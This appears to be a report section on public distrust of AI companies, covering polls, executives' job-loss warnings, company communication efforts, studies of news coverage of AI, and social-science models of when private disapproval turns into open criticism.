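AI companies train their models on books, articles, pictures and music, often without asking the people who made them, and most people object to this. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 90% of the public opposed letting companies train on copyrighted material without explicit consent, while 4% were in favour. Even among people who work on AI and language technology, 64% were opposed and 31% in favour.

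Because nearly everyone holds this view, it does little to explain who distrusts the companies. If 90% of Americans held it, and 59% had little or no confidence in the companies, at least 31% would object to the practice without having lost confidence. Many people may also give this opinion when asked without feeling strongly about it. An illustrator who has lost commissions to an image generator is likely to feel much more strongly, but there are too few illustrators to change the result of a national poll.

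Harm to children could create distrust even among people who find chatbots useful, because it suggests that a company put growth ahead of safety. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI and alleged that ChatGPT had helped him plan it. Social media had already made parents ready to believe such claims. In 2026 a ruling ordered Meta to pay nearly $1 billion over its products' harms to children and teenagers, Common Dreams reports. Axios' *AI's biggest threats* (2026) puts harm to children first among the threats to AI's reputation and suggests that people who saw what social media did now assume AI will be worse.

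That ranking is the journalists' judgement. The timing is consistent with it, since trust in businesses' use of AI fell in the year after the Raine family sued. But most parents of teenagers are over 30, and trust fell much less among older adults than among the under-30s. A large effect on parents should have produced a larger fall among older adults. Lawsuits may matter more in future, because a trial produces evidence and headlines for months.

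### Should executives stop warning people?

Some people in the AI industry think the industry has frightened its own customers. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, complained that executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public", according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026). Amodei repeated his concern about a "serious employment crisis" just after Anthropic unveiled a model so powerful that the company gave only a few partners access. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* reports that Altman called this "fear-based marketing". Altman himself has also talked about job losses for years.

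The charge that AI companies' warnings are marketing is plausible. A technology that could abolish half of office work must be worth a lot of money, and if it is also dangerous, investors may conclude that only a few careful companies should build it. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, said on an industry call that the warnings were part fundraising and part self-justification, with some ego and desire for audience engagement. But executives can sincerely believe a forecast that also helps them raise money. Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, told Axios that some executives are genuinely concerned and that their honesty could partly make up for slow regulation.

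The main argument for warning people about job losses is that AI companies owe it to them. If Amodei really expects half of entry-level office jobs to disappear, keeping quiet would leave workers and governments less time to prepare. A company that privately expected mass unemployment but advertised only the benefits would also deserve distrust once people found out. The best counterargument is that a sincere forecast can be wrong, and students may choose different careers because of it. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, made a version of this point in an April 2026 interview, saying that several extreme predictions had not come true and that some of the talk was "not necessarily responsible" (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better*). A year earlier, according to Gizmodo, Lehane had said it was important to "really be straight up" about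 the groups of workers AI might displace.

People disagree about whether the warnings reduced trust. The investor Gavin Baker said in August 2026 that Amodei's warnings had contributed to the American backlash, especially against data centres, and that he should be a more positive advocate for his industry. According to the fullest account of Amodei's reply, Sizov's Ukrainian article *Negative reaction to AI is "fundamentally a crisis of trust"* (2026), he said that his writing gave about equal space to risks and benefits, and denied that warnings by him or any other AI leader were the main cause of negative opinion. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist* (2026) also covered the reply. Gioino (2026) sides with the critics in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, arguing that airlines discovered that naming a fear about your own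 product is worse than saying nothing.

Amodei seems right about the main cause. Pew found the same level of distrust in companies in August 2024 and February 2026, although his most famous forecast came between the two surveys. The share of people who told YouGov they expected fewer jobs also did not change significantly between September 2025 and February 2026. Earlier warnings could still have contributed to the high starting level, because Musk and other technology figures publicly called for a pause in AI development in March 2023, two months before Gallup's first survey.

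Warnings can lower trust in an AI product, at least immediately after people read them. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) examined how people judge chatbots' answers to health questions. The 384 participants who saw one of several kinds of risk message gave an average trust score of 2.73, compared with 3.13 among the 116 who saw none. The difference is nearly half a standard deviation, which is fairly large for a few lines of text. The messages did not make people more confident about when to rely on the chatbot. The study did not measure trust in the company, and a label about medical errors is very different from a chief executive's forecast about unemployment.

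A researcher could test Baker's claim by randomly dividing a sample into three equal groups. One group would see Amodei's forecast, another would see the same forecast from an independent economist, and the third would see an unrelated statement. The researcher would then ask everyone about Anthropic and about AI companies in general. Asking about both matters because a warning might make the speaker look honest and the industry look dangerous. No experiment of this kind seems to exist. People who know Anthropic tend to view it favorably, which is consistent with that possibility, but they may like it for other reasons.

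People can believe a warning from executives they don't trust. In the King's College London survey, 56% of the British public agreed with Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs, while only 25% agreed with the World Economic Forum's prediction that AI would create twice as many jobs as it displaced by 2030. The survey didn't test why, but bad news about a product may be more credible when it comes from the seller.

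### How the companies have responded

OpenAI has put much effort into shaping public conversation about AI. In April 2026 it bought TBPN, a daily online talk show about technology and business. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, wrote in the announcement that the "standard communications playbook" did not suit the company and that it had a responsibility to help create a space for constructive conversation about AI (OpenAI, 2026). The show would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. Altman said he did not expect the hosts to go any easier on OpenAI (Axios, *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*, 2026).

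The promise of independence is hard to reconcile with the rest of the arrangement. TBPN reports to Lehane, whose job includes defending OpenAI, and Simo also wanted its team to help with the company's marketing. TBPN's audience is mostly people in the technology business. People outside it who worry about, for example, their electricity bills are unlikely to watch a three-hour weekday programme about start-ups.

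Lehane aims his own campaign at people like her. He told the San Francisco Standard that AI companies "need to do a much better job" of explaining why AI will be good for people and their families, and he rejected both the "doomers" and those who promise everyone a beach house. He learned his trade in political crisis management. Transformer's *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight* reports that he worked in the Clinton White House and later co-wrote a damage-control book that advised readers to "Respond with Overwhelming Force". One former OpenAI employee remembered reading about his earlier campaign for the cryptocurrency industry and wondering why OpenAI employed him.

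Anthropic set up an in-house research institute. In its announcement, the company says the institute will report candidly on what the company learns about AI's effects and will listen to workers who face displacement. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leads the institute, which combines the teams that study dangerous capabilities, social effects and the economy. Its first recruits included the economist Anton Korinek. The staff can see information that outsiders can't, so their research could be valuable. But Anthropic pays them, so sceptics have little reason to take encouraging findings on trust.

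In August 2026, Amodei went further than most executives have. He called the problem a crisis of trust and said the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not delivered on their promises (Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*). He made the remark weeks before Anthropic's expected stock market listing, when the company had an unusually strong interest in its public image.

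### Bad communication or bad conduct?

Wilkins (2026) reports in *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* that Americans have become more familiar with AI and more negative about it at the same time. That is a bad sign for Lehane's approach, which assumes that people would think better of AI if somebody explained it properly, and for Trump's view, as Krugman describes it, that the public's dislike is a marketing problem. The finding doesn't prove that learning about AI puts people off, since bad news may have caused both changes, and trust in the companies is still higher among regular users.

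Critics who blame the companies' conduct for this distrust point to differences between what the companies say and what they do. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* gives examples. OpenAI published a paper proposing a public wealth fund to share the gains from AI, but also supported an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for large-scale harms. (Anthropic opposed the bill.) Microsoft promised to protect communities near its data centres from higher bills but provided no independent way to check. In TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI*, Benedict Collins says more bluntly that AI has a crisis of trust "because it can't be trusted".

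Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation. In October 2026, Yildirim reported in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that Brockman was withdrawing his support after an intense backlash, which suggests that public anger can change how executives spend their money.

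Yet few Americans can have formed their opinion of OpenAI from a bill in Illinois. A quarter of registered voters had not heard of the company in March 2026, and people who struggle to tell AI companies apart can't reward the better-behaved ones. The companies' conduct explains distrust more convincingly when people can see it for themselves, for example when a developer wants to build a data centre on the edge of town or a search engine puts an AI answer above the results. Polls on data centres support this, since voters liked the companies' promise to pay for their own power and wanted a law to enforce it, which better explanations from the companies would not give them.

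None of these responses has measurably improved opinion. Gallup's survey in May 2026, a month after OpenAI bought TBPN, found less trust in businesses' use of AI than a year earlier. Opposition to data centres kept growing after large technology companies signed the pledge on electricity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas*. In November, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five high-quality surveys of opinion on AI and found more negative than positive answers in every one.

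A campaign could raise trust slightly without the change showing up in these surveys. If one adult in ten saw an OpenAI campaign, and it raised trust in the company by ten points among them, the national figure would rise by only one point, which is too small to distinguish from chance in most polls. OpenAI could detect an effect of that size by running a campaign in randomly chosen cities, then asking people there and in other cities whether they trust the company.

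## How the news covers AI companies and their leaders

Most people depend on journalists for much of what they know about how AI companies behave. People in the industry complain that the coverage is relentlessly negative, while critics complain that reporters repeat whatever executives tell them. The research gives more support to the critics, at least on whom reporters quote. But researchers have studied coverage of AI far more than coverage of AI companies, and they have published hardly any figures on how favorably reporters treat OpenAI, Google or their leaders.

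### How a content analysis works

A content analysis turns a collection of articles into numbers. Researchers choose outlets and dates, gather the articles that fit a rule, and label (or "code") each one for tone, topic and the people quoted.

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal that dealt with AI in the title or first paragraph. The articles were published between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Three graduate students coded each article by hand on 40 points, such as whether benefits or costs were more prominent and whether the people quoted had a stake in the product.

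Coders sometimes disagree, so researchers have them label some of the same articles and measure how well they match. The simple percentage of matches can mislead. Suppose two coders each label 5 of 100 articles as negative, but pick different ones. They match on 90 articles without having agreed on a single negative one. The usual measure, Krippendorff's alpha, compares their disagreement with what chance would produce:

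alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If two people each labelled a random 5% of articles as negative, they would disagree on about 9.5% of all the articles. These coders disagreed on 10%, so their alpha is about −0.05, no better than guessing. If each had labelled 30% as negative and they had still disagreed on 10%, their alpha would be about 0.76, because random labelling would produce 42% disagreement. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and the students in the newspaper study generally scored above 0.80.

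Language models can categorize far more articles than students can. For *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), Piper and Pearman downloaded 48,201 articles containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence" from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Some were false matches, such as stories about Air India. They tested four automatic filters against 100 articles they had labelled themselves, and the best filter left 8,924 articles about AI.

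They then had two models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, label each article's tone and pick keywords for its moral. They used eight versions of the instructions, because small changes in wording can change a model's answers. People who checked a sample judged 96% of the OpenAI model's keywords and 82% of the Google model's at least moderately relevant, but they did not check the tone labels.

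### From product launches to scandals

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher at the University of Southern California, set out in October 2016 to show that technology reporters were too soft on the companies. In Techdirt's *Donald Trump Caused The Techlash*, she recounts finding the opposite in her data for 2017, as investigations of business practices took over from flattering stories about products. She considers the 2016 election the tipping point. Until then, according to USC Annenberg's *The reboot of tech PR*, blogs such as TechCrunch and the mainstream outlets that followed them had focused on leading companies and their launches.

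Coverage of AI was slower to change. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) analysed eight months of British reporting on AI. The outlets were the Telegraph, the Mail, the Guardian, HuffPost, the BBC and the British edition of Wired (Wolfson College, *Making Robots Public*, 2019). Nearly 60% of the articles were tied to a company's product, announcement or initiative. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning outlets emphasised ethics and discrimination.

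While the press was investigating Facebook, British reporters still covered AI largely as a series of new products. They may not have connected AI with the social media scandals. Research elsewhere found similar coverage. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites a Canadian study that found very few critical voices in established media, and a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage.

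### The tone of AI coverage

Several newer studies measure tone, though their methods differ. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers 20,581 news headlines. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) uses 498 hand-coded articles about AI in Danish companies. CARMA, which sells media monitoring to communications departments, analyses about 500 leading outlets worldwide. It published its 2025 results in *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, and its insights director, Sanchis (2026), reported those for the first half of 2026 in *Perceptions of AI*.

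| Study | Material | Period | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles, three US newspapers | July 2021 – June 2022 | 46% | 37% |
| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | 20,581 headlines | August 2024 – July 2025 | 18% | 5% |
| Constructive Institute | 498 Danish articles | 2025 | 47% | 21% |
| CARMA | 12,000 articles worldwide | 2025 | 57% | 13% |
| Sanchis | 6,006 articles worldwide | January – June 2026 | 47% | 28% |

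Positive coverage outweighs negative coverage in every row, but the figures vary widely because the researchers counted different things. Many headlines just announce an event, and about three-quarters of all the headlines in the headline study were neutral. The Danish study covered only companies using AI, which leaves out most stories about war and crime. In the American newspaper study, "positive" means that benefits were more prominent than costs.

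That study's result also depends heavily on the Wall Street Journal, which supplied almost half the articles. Benefits were more prominent than costs in 58% of the Journal's articles, compared with 38% of the New York Times's and 29% of the Washington Post's. If each newspaper counted equally, benefits would lead in 42% of articles and costs in 40%.

CARMA's two figures are the best evidence of change, because the same firm produced both. The share of negative articles more than doubled within about a year. Sanchis points to stories about cybercrime, misinformation, lawsuits, job losses and the use of AI in war. CARMA also expanded its sample from 37 countries and territories to 45, which may have affected the result. But if the new markets supplied a fifth of the 2026 articles and coverage elsewhere had not changed, about 88% of their articles would have to be negative to account for the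 increase, which is hard to believe. A bigger weakness is that CARMA's report gives no figure for how well its coders agreed.

### Coverage of particular companies

An article's tone toward AI can differ from its tone toward an AI company. Sanchis lists a headline about Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon as an example of negative AI coverage, but elsewhere says such clashes helped the company benefit from its "good guy" image. Both could be right, since a story about AI in war can make the technology look alarming and the company that objected look good. A study that gives each article a single tone score can't show this difference.

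CARMA measures how much attention each company and leader receives. Anthropic's share of coverage of AI companies rose from 4% in 2025 to 17% in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI's hardly changed, from 22% to 21%. The table shows the shares for leaders.

| Leader | 2025 | January – June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 27% | 30% |
| Sam Altman | 33% | 28% |
| Dario Amodei | 4% | 17% |
| Jensen Huang | 13% | 10% |
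| Mark Zuckerberg | 9% | 4% |
| Satya Nadella | 5% | 3% |

These figures measure prominence, not approval. Musk leads the list partly because regulators were investigating xAI's chatbot, Grok. But the figures help explain why so few people recognised Amodei in polls in early 2026, since he had received little coverage until a few months before.

There is much less evidence on the tone of coverage of the companies. Sanchis charts it without giving numbers, and notes that a noticeably higher proportion of xAI's coverage was negative. The closest figures for leaders cover chief executives in general. About 11% of the AI coverage featuring them was linked to layoffs, and 52% of that layoff coverage was negative and 18% positive. The companies involved included banks such as HSBC and Barclays, so these figures are weak evidence of how the news covers Altman or Amodei.

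Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that New York Times coverage from January to March 2024 cast some AI companies as heroes and others as villains, with Anthropic set against OpenAI. She based this on her reading of the articles and did not count how many followed the pattern. A better study would rate each article's tone toward the product, the company and the leader separately. Nobody seems to have published a large study of this kind.

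### Does the press repeat what companies tell it?

In *Whoops, The Tech Press Mythologized Another Unethical Asshole*, the journalist Karl Bode calls deferential reporting "CEO said a thing!" journalism, meaning stories that repeat an executive's claims without context or correction. He thinks such stories helped build up Altman, as they had earlier built up Musk.

People from companies dominate the coverage. In Barakat's sample, 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry, while 3.5% of those mentioned came from civil society organisations, such as charities and campaign groups. The newspaper also tended to present company staff as experts, but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Worldwide, chief executives and other senior executives made up 55% of the main commentators on AI in the first half of 2026, according to Sanchis. Academics made up 14% and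 unions 1%.

The choice of sources goes together with tone. Vicsek and colleagues divided their articles by whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion:

| People quoted | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

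The pattern is strong, but it does not prove that quoting executives makes a story favourable, because the subject of the story could determine both the sources and the tone. A reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the company, while one investigating a biased algorithm will look for people it harmed.

Reporters can also quote a company and disagree with it. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% in the New York Times and 7% in the Wall Street Journal were still mostly about AI's downsides, because the journalists added their own criticism. These percentages are based on small numbers of articles. Across all three newspapers, complaints that AI had fallen short of its promises were more common than grand predictions, which were usually limited to a sentence or two linked to someone from the industry. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*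 describes a study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from 2020 to 2023 that also found more critical reporting than people had assumed.

The complaint that news coverage defers to AI companies is well founded about who gets to speak, but weaker about what journalists write. It was most accurate before ChatGPT's release.

OpenAI's payments to news organisations also give them a reason to criticise the company less. The journalism magazine CJR reports that the Associated Press, Axel Springer, Le Monde, Prisa Media and the Financial Times had signed licensing deals with OpenAI by the spring of 2024. OpenAI also pays for AI projects in local newsrooms, including through a programme described in Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026).

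Other publishers have a reason to be hard on AI companies. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and Sulzberger, in *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how)*, told other publishers that their profession had been too quiet about "abuses by AI companies". Yet two-thirds of the people quoted in Barakat's sample, which begins just after the lawsuit, came from the technology industry, so a newspaper can apparently sue an AI company and still rely on the industry for quotes. None of these studies compares outlets that have licensing deals with outlets that are suing, which would be a good test of whether money affects coverage.

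### Is the press hostile?

Complaints that the press is hostile to AI are older than ChatGPT. Nielsen quotes the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who called AI coverage "sensationalised crap". He also reports that many technologists privately complain about an obsession with killer robots. Weiss-Blatt, who documented the press's turn against technology companies, now criticises what she calls an "AI panic". She argues that journalists play up the possibility of human extinction and distract readers from present harms such as discrimination.

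American news is more negative than news elsewhere, both about AI and about other subjects. Piper and Pearman compared articles about AI with articles from the same outlets that turned up in the search but were mainly about something else. In North America, 33% of the AI articles were negative, compared with 41% of the others. In the other three regions, 13–15% of the AI articles and 15–25% of the others were negative. The share of negative AI stories in American news is therefore not evidence that reporters are especially hostile to AI.

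That is a fairly low standard, because "everything else" includes wars and crimes. Coverage of another industry, such as drug companies or banks, would be a fairer comparison. The articles also end in September 2024, before the rise in negative coverage that CARMA recorded.

Piper and Pearman also found that North American articles about AI were 15 percentage points more likely than those from elsewhere to carry a cautionary moral. The gap shrank to five points when they compared articles of similar tone, which they take as evidence that general negativity accounts for most of the caution. But a warning about AI usually makes an article's tone negative, so adjusting for tone would shrink the gap whatever its cause. The comparison with other news is better evidence.

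Before ChatGPT, disaster stories about AI were rare in the newspapers. Only five of the 208 articles in the American study mentioned massive job losses from AI, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. More recently, *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal assigned responsibility for AI's ethical problems to society more often than to individuals, which suggests that the two newspapers were not determined to blame particular executives.

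Overall, the evidence suggests that news coverage is not reflexively hostile to AI, though it had become much more critical by 2026. Coverage may still be hostile to particular leaders, but hardly anyone has measured that.

### Does coverage lead opinion or follow it?

Hostile coverage probably did not create most of the public's distrust. Before ChatGPT's release, coverage of AI in the three American newspapers was mixed or mildly favourable, and studies elsewhere found mostly positive coverage. Yet by May 2023, 79% of Americans distrusted businesses' use of AI. Coverage increased sharply between the release and that May, which could have changed some minds, but probably not enough to explain so large a majority.

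Between 2025 and 2026, coverage became more negative and Americans' trust in businesses' use of AI fell, as one would expect if opinion followed the news. But in CARMA's surveys, the share of people around the world who named trust as their strongest feeling about AI rose from 28% to 33%, while the share of AI coverage in which CARMA detected trust fell from 35% to 26%. Sanchis suggests that people were relying on their own experience of chatbots. If so, news may affect opinions of the technology less than opinions of the companies, whose conduct people seldom see for themselves.

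*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares surveys of the Swiss from 2022 and 2023 and finds that they became less accepting of AI and wanted more human control over it. The paper suggests that reports of chatbots' errors and biases contributed, and that differences in news coverage may partly explain why opinion shifted differently in the country's language regions. It leaves analysis of that coverage to future research. The regions would suit such a study because they share a national government and have access to the same chatbots, but their residents read different newspapers.

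Timing can help show whether news coverage leads public opinion or follows it. If a pollster asked about trust in AI companies every month for five years, and researchers coded the news for the same months, the researchers could test whether January's coverage helps predict February's trust after accounting for January's trust. They could then test the reverse. Statisticians call this kind of relationship Granger causality, but it doesn't prove causation. A wave of layoffs might make the news in January and turn people against the companies in February, even if nobody read the articles. The data for such a test don't exist, because pollsters ask about trust in the companies too rarely.

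An experiment would show more clearly how news coverage affects attitudes toward AI companies. Regional newspapers could agree to publish investigations of these companies in randomly chosen weeks, and pollsters could survey people in each area before and after. Asking people what they read is less reliable, because those who already distrust OpenAI may seek out bad news about it. The effects may also be mixed, since a study cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* found that following AI news could produce both trust and fear.

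Coverage certainly follows opinion in one respect, which is that polls themselves become news.

### How "don't trust" became "hate"

In the CNBC poll, most young adults chose "don't trust" for each of the nine executives when asked whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI. Futurism, a technology news site, published Wilkins's article about the poll under the headline "Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately That It's Almost Hard to Believe".

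The article reports the survey question and figures correctly but changes their meaning. It calls the results "appalling approval ratings", although the survey did not ask whether respondents approved of the executives. The summary under the headline describes the nine executives as "deeply loathed", and the headline refers to passionate hatred. The article also does not mention that respondents could not answer "no opinion".

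Hatred is different from distrust, and the closest available poll measure of it is Verasight's "very unfavourable" answer. About one in six adults chose that answer for Altman, far fewer than the share of young adults who distrusted him. Part of the gap may be because Verasight surveyed adults of all ages.

Other outlets presented the same results differently. Gizmodo wrote that young people "overwhelmingly distrusted" technology executives, which is close to what the poll found. TechSpot reported which executives respondents trusted most and least, but opened by saying that the job of chief executive attracts people with psychopathic traits. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) singled out Amodei, although Palantir's two leaders did worse, and left the respondents' age out of the headline.

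CNBC led with young people's views of democratic socialism. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), apparently about the same survey, had the headline "Thumbs down on everything". If young adults are unhappy with most of the institutions and people they are asked about, their distrust of Altman partly reflects a broader dissatisfaction.

Five days after Wilkins's article, Futurism used a poll about AI to judge the companies. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly*, reported Pew's finding that most Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and concluded that the more people see of AI, "the less they trust it". Pew did not mention trust or the industry in its question.

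Exaggerated headlines may do little to change readers' own opinions of Altman or Amodei, but they could change what readers think other people believe. Someone who sees only the word "hate" will assume that young adults are angrier than the poll showed.

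## How private disapproval becomes open criticism

People decide whether to voice a criticism partly by guessing what their listeners think. A headline about widespread hatred of AI executives can therefore affect what readers say even if it doesn't change their opinions. Someone who thinks most of her colleagues dislike OpenAI can criticize it over lunch more comfortably than a coworker who thinks she is the only one who does. Social scientists have studied such guesses for about a century, mostly in research on race, revolutions, immigration and climate change. Much, but not all, of what they found applies to criticism of companies.

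### A rule for speaking up

A simple rule describes the decision. Let *b* be what a person gains by voicing a criticism, such as the relief of being honest or the chance to persuade someone. Let *c* be what she would lose if every listener disagreed, and let *p* be the share of listeners she expects to agree. She speaks if the benefit exceeds the penalty she expects:

b > c × (1 − p)

Suppose b is 2 and c is 5. The expected penalty is then 5 × (1 − p), which is less than 2 only if p is above 0.6. If she guesses that half of her listeners agree with her, she expects a penalty of 2.5 and stays silent. But if 70% actually agree, the expected penalty is only 1.5, and she would have been better off speaking. If everyone who agrees with her makes the same guess and has the same b and c, none of them speaks, so nobody has a reason to guess differently.

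Solving the rule for p gives a cut-off of 1 − b/c, which is 0.6 in this example. People with more to lose have higher cut-offs. If everyone in a group guesses that the share is 0.5 and then learns that it is 0.7, only those with cut-offs between the two numbers will start speaking. Someone with a cut-off of 0.4 was already speaking, and someone with a cut-off of 0.8 will stay quiet even though she now knows that most people agree with her. She would speak only if the penalty were smaller or the benefit larger.

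### When a group misjudges itself

The silent majority in this example is a case of pluralistic ignorance. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the research, describes such a group as confidently mistaken about itself rather than unsure. In one of the earliest studies, from about 1931, most white members of American college fraternities said privately that they had no objection to admitting racial minorities, but most also voted to keep them out. They wrongly believed that the others objected.

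A change in private attitudes is therefore not enough to change a norm, because the group also has to notice the change. The review gives many examples of groups that were slow to notice, including white Americans who had stopped supporting segregation but thought other white people still supported it.

People can also overestimate how many others share a view. At Vassar, a liberal American college, students surveyed around 1970 thought their fellow students were more liberal than they were, apparently because the most liberal people on campus were also the loudest. Similarly, a few loud critics of AI companies could make hostility look more common than it is, and some people would then speak freely because they overestimate how many listeners agree.

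### A crowd of 100

People often judge what others think by watching what they do. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) analyzes what happens when everyone in a group does this. Each person has a threshold, which is the share of the group that must already be acting before she will act too. It might be zero for someone willing to act first, or 80% for someone who waits for most of the group.

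Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, and the person with a threshold of 1 joins in. The person with a threshold of 2 then joins them, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

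If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody joins in and the riot ends there. Reporters would probably describe the original crowd as radicals and the new one as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

The general version is a short equation. If r(t) is the share of the group acting at time t, and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are x or lower, then

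r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

Suppose 10% of a company's staff would criticise its AI supplier whatever anyone else did, another 15% would join once 10% had spoken, another 5% would join once 25% had, and the remaining 70% would join only once 40% had. Open criticism would grow from 10% to 25% to 30% and then stop. If a single event briefly raised it to 40%, the rest of the staff would join too.

Granovetter also considered a crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. By his equation, about four people act if the standard deviation is 12, and almost everyone acts if it is 13. The slightly wider curve includes a few more people with low thresholds, enough to keep the process going. Two groups with the same average willingness to criticise a company can therefore behave very differently, and a poll that reports only the average can't show which group is about to change.

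The model leaves out some things that matter for critics of companies. In the model, everyone in the square can see everyone else, whereas an employee sees mainly her own team. The simple version also assumes that nobody who has joined drops out, but real critics sometimes lose a job or a friend, and others notice. Thresholds also depend on a person's position. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured teachers.

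### Silence or false agreement

A person who disapproves of something that others seem to like can stay silent or pretend to like it too. Two well-known theories start from these choices.

In *The Spiral of Silence* (1974), the German pollster Noelle-Neumann argued that people fear isolation and constantly watch which opinions are gaining ground. People who think their side is winning speak confidently, while those who think theirs is losing go quiet. The losing side then looks smaller than it is, which silences more of its members. She defined public opinion as the opinion that people can voice in public without fear of sanctions, which is close to what this report means by socially acceptable criticism.

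Her institute tested the idea by asking West Germans to imagine a long train journey on which other passengers were discussing a controversial subject. In August 1972 it compared two groups of people who expected the country to become socialist. Among those who welcomed the prospect, 53% wanted to join the conversation, compared with 28% of those who thought it a danger, although the worried group was larger. Age can't account for this 25-point gap. The supporters of socialism may have been younger, and young people were more willing to discuss controversial subjects, but the difference between people under 30 and people over 60 was only 15 points. Supporters were also more willing to talk than the worried group both among people interested in politics (67% to 43%) and among people who weren't (34% to 16%).

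Noelle-Neumann thought people's willingness to speak out depended more on where they expected opinion to go than on the current majority. In January 1971, West Germans were about evenly split over recognising East Germany, and supporters and opponents were about equally likely to think most people were on their side. But 70% of supporters expected support to grow within a year, while only 29% of opponents expected opposition to grow. By her theory, critics of AI companies could become outspoken while in the minority if they believed opinion was moving their way.

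Her own data included exceptions on two of the twelve topics, where a losing minority of 17% to 25% was at least as willing to talk as the majority. She called such people a hard core who had got used to isolation. *Determinanten oeffentlicher Kommunikationsbereitschaft* (Fuchs et al., 1991) poses a more serious challenge. It reports a later German survey in which people's readiness to speak in public was unrelated to whether they thought they were in the majority. The spiral is therefore better treated as a possibility than as a general law, and it is most likely where people have a real penalty to fear.

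The second theory concerns preference falsification. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) wanted to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure, but he was gone 16 months later. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini privately expected the Shah to survive.

In Kuran's model, each person weighs the reputation she gains from a public position against the discomfort of hiding her real opinion. As long as the opposition looks weak, many people who hate the government support it in public. When a minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger, a few of them join it, which makes it larger still. After the revolution, the grievances people had been hiding are visible, so the revolution looks inevitable. Some people who join late still privately prefer the old government and now pretend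 to oppose it.

The two theories predict different things about a firm whose staff privately dislike the AI company it buys from:

| | Spiral of silence | Preference falsification |
|---|---|---|
| What a disapproving employee does | Says nothing | Praises the company |
| What her colleagues conclude | There are few critics | There are few critics and many admirers |
| How opinion in the office changes | Step by step, in the direction people expect | Suddenly, often to everyone's surprise |
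| Whether a survey could give warning | Yes, by asking who is willing to speak | Only if staff trust it to keep their answers secret |

*The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which each person can speak honestly, speak falsely or stay silent. The choice depends on how well a statement fits the person's own opinion, how well it fits what they think others believe, and the downside of taking any side. Suppose an employee's dislike of the company counts for 1.2, pressure from colleagues she thinks admire it counts for 1.6, and the downside of taking a side counts for 0.3. Criticism scores 1.2 − 1.6 − 0.3 = −0.7, praise scores 1.6 − 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.1, and silence scores zero, so she praises the company.

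If the penalty for taking a side is 0.5 instead, praise scores −0.1 and she says nothing. If the penalty stays at 0.3 but she learns that fewer colleagues are admirers than she thought, and the pressure falls to 0.8, criticism scores 0.1 and she criticizes openly. The same person can therefore fit either theory, depending on how much her workplace discourages controversy of any kind.

In this model, pluralistic ignorance can also arise without anyone staying silent or lying, because people change their own minds faster than they update their beliefs about what others think. Long silence may even change private opinion. Lütz and Wardil (2024), in *The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance*, simulated groups whose members sometimes adopt the attitude they have been displaying. When members copied one another too readily, hardly anyone spoke first, and the hidden opinion eventually died out. Both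 results come from simulations, so they show what could happen under the models' assumptions, not how often it happens.

### An election result and a stigmatised opinion

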